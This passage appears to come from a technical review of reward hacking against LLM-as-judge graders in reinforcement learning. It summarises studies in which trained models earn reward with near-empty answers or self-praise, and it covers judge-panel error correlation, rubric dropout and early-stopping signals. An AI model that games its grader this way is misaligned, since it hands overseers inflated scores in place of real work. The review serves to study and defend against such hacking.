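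Some graders accept answers with almost no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only a stock opening phrase. The grader, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked them correct even though it had the reference answer. On a set of general questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted such near-empty answers 66% of the time on average, while GPT-4o accepted them 10% of the time and Claude 4 accepted them 0.7% of the time. A correctness gate doesn't protect against these answers, because the correctness grader itself accepts them.

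Retraining the grader worked well against this trick. The researchers labelled the first sentence of each of 20,000 solutions as wrong and added these examples to a grader's training data. The retrained graders rejected nearly all the near-empty answers, including kinds they had not trained on, although the larger one still accepted about 5% of some kinds on one dataset. The smaller one agreed with human markers about as well as the best existing graders. Taking a majority vote over several runs of the same grader was not a reliable defence, as one would expect if it makes the same mistake each time.

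Not every weakness in a grader leads to hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature was already common in successful answers. In the other two settings, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to discover in time. On a health benchmark, training with the self-praise bias lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

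A more accurate grader reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training grader that all three reference models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both graders made the same kinds in similar proportions. In a third of cases, a criterion required two things and the grader gave credit for meeting only one. Splitting such criteria into separate terms would let a product penalise the missing half, though the researchers didn't test this.

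### Panels of graders

The obvious way to guard against one grader's mistakes is to use several graders. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models among the prevalent defences against over-optimisation, and the recommender system that ByteDance tested on shoppers did better with three reward models than with one. An ensemble helps more when its members make different mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language models that judge which of two answers is better. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel contains about as much information as

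n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel used five open-weight models with two prompts each. The correlation was 0.21, so its ten judges were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate, at 92% on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4 judges. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones raised the figure to 3.8. On the main test, however, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, so more independent evidence didn't mean better decisions.

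In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found even less independence among models judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

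Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that specialised decision models made many of the same errors as general language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

These studies asked every judge the same question, but the terms of a multi-term reward measure different things. A model that misjudges correctness may still count words accurately, so errors on different terms could be less correlated than these figures suggest. However, the studies also used ordinary answers rather than answers from a model trained to get high scores from the judges. A trick that works on one language model may work on several, and training would then select for it. Measuring some terms without a language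 model, with a token count or a test suite for example, avoids that weakness.

Another approach reduces the reward wherever the members of an ensemble disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents with such a method, in small grid worlds and simulated control tasks with artificial annotators. The method assumes that large reward errors come with large disagreement. If a trick causes the same error in every member, the members agree and the method applies no discount.

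### Held-out checks and early stopping

A designer can also score the model during training with a grader that isn't used in the reward, and stop when that score begins to fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) took such scores every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout*. On medical questions, the training grader's score kept rising to 72%, while a stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the graders can't explain one score rising while the other falls.

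The proposed remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on satisfying any one of them. For the largest model, leaving out about half raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Scores still declined, but more slowly. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have kept a score of 67.5%, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the peak was chosen using the same questions.

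Yang and colleagues used weighted averages, which suit leaving out terms better than a product does. If the designer drops each term from the product half the time, an output that scores zero on only one term avoids a zero reward half the time. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one also changes the exponents, and group standardisation doesn't cancel that change, though it does cancel a constant factor.

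The stronger grader that Yang and colleagues used cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no second grader. The model writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers compare the average log-probability per token that the model gives those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 or higher with the reference models' scores and peaked within 100 training steps of when those scores did. With the weaker grader, the training reward gave no useful signal of when to stop. Each setting had only one training run, so the method's reliability across random seeds is unknown.

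Both this signal and a stronger grader with the same rubric can reveal that the training grader is making mistakes, but neither can reveal an objective the rubric omits. At the end of the medical run with the more accurate grader, the reference models' rubric scores were still near their highest, but the same models preferred most of the untrained model's answers when they judged without the rubric.
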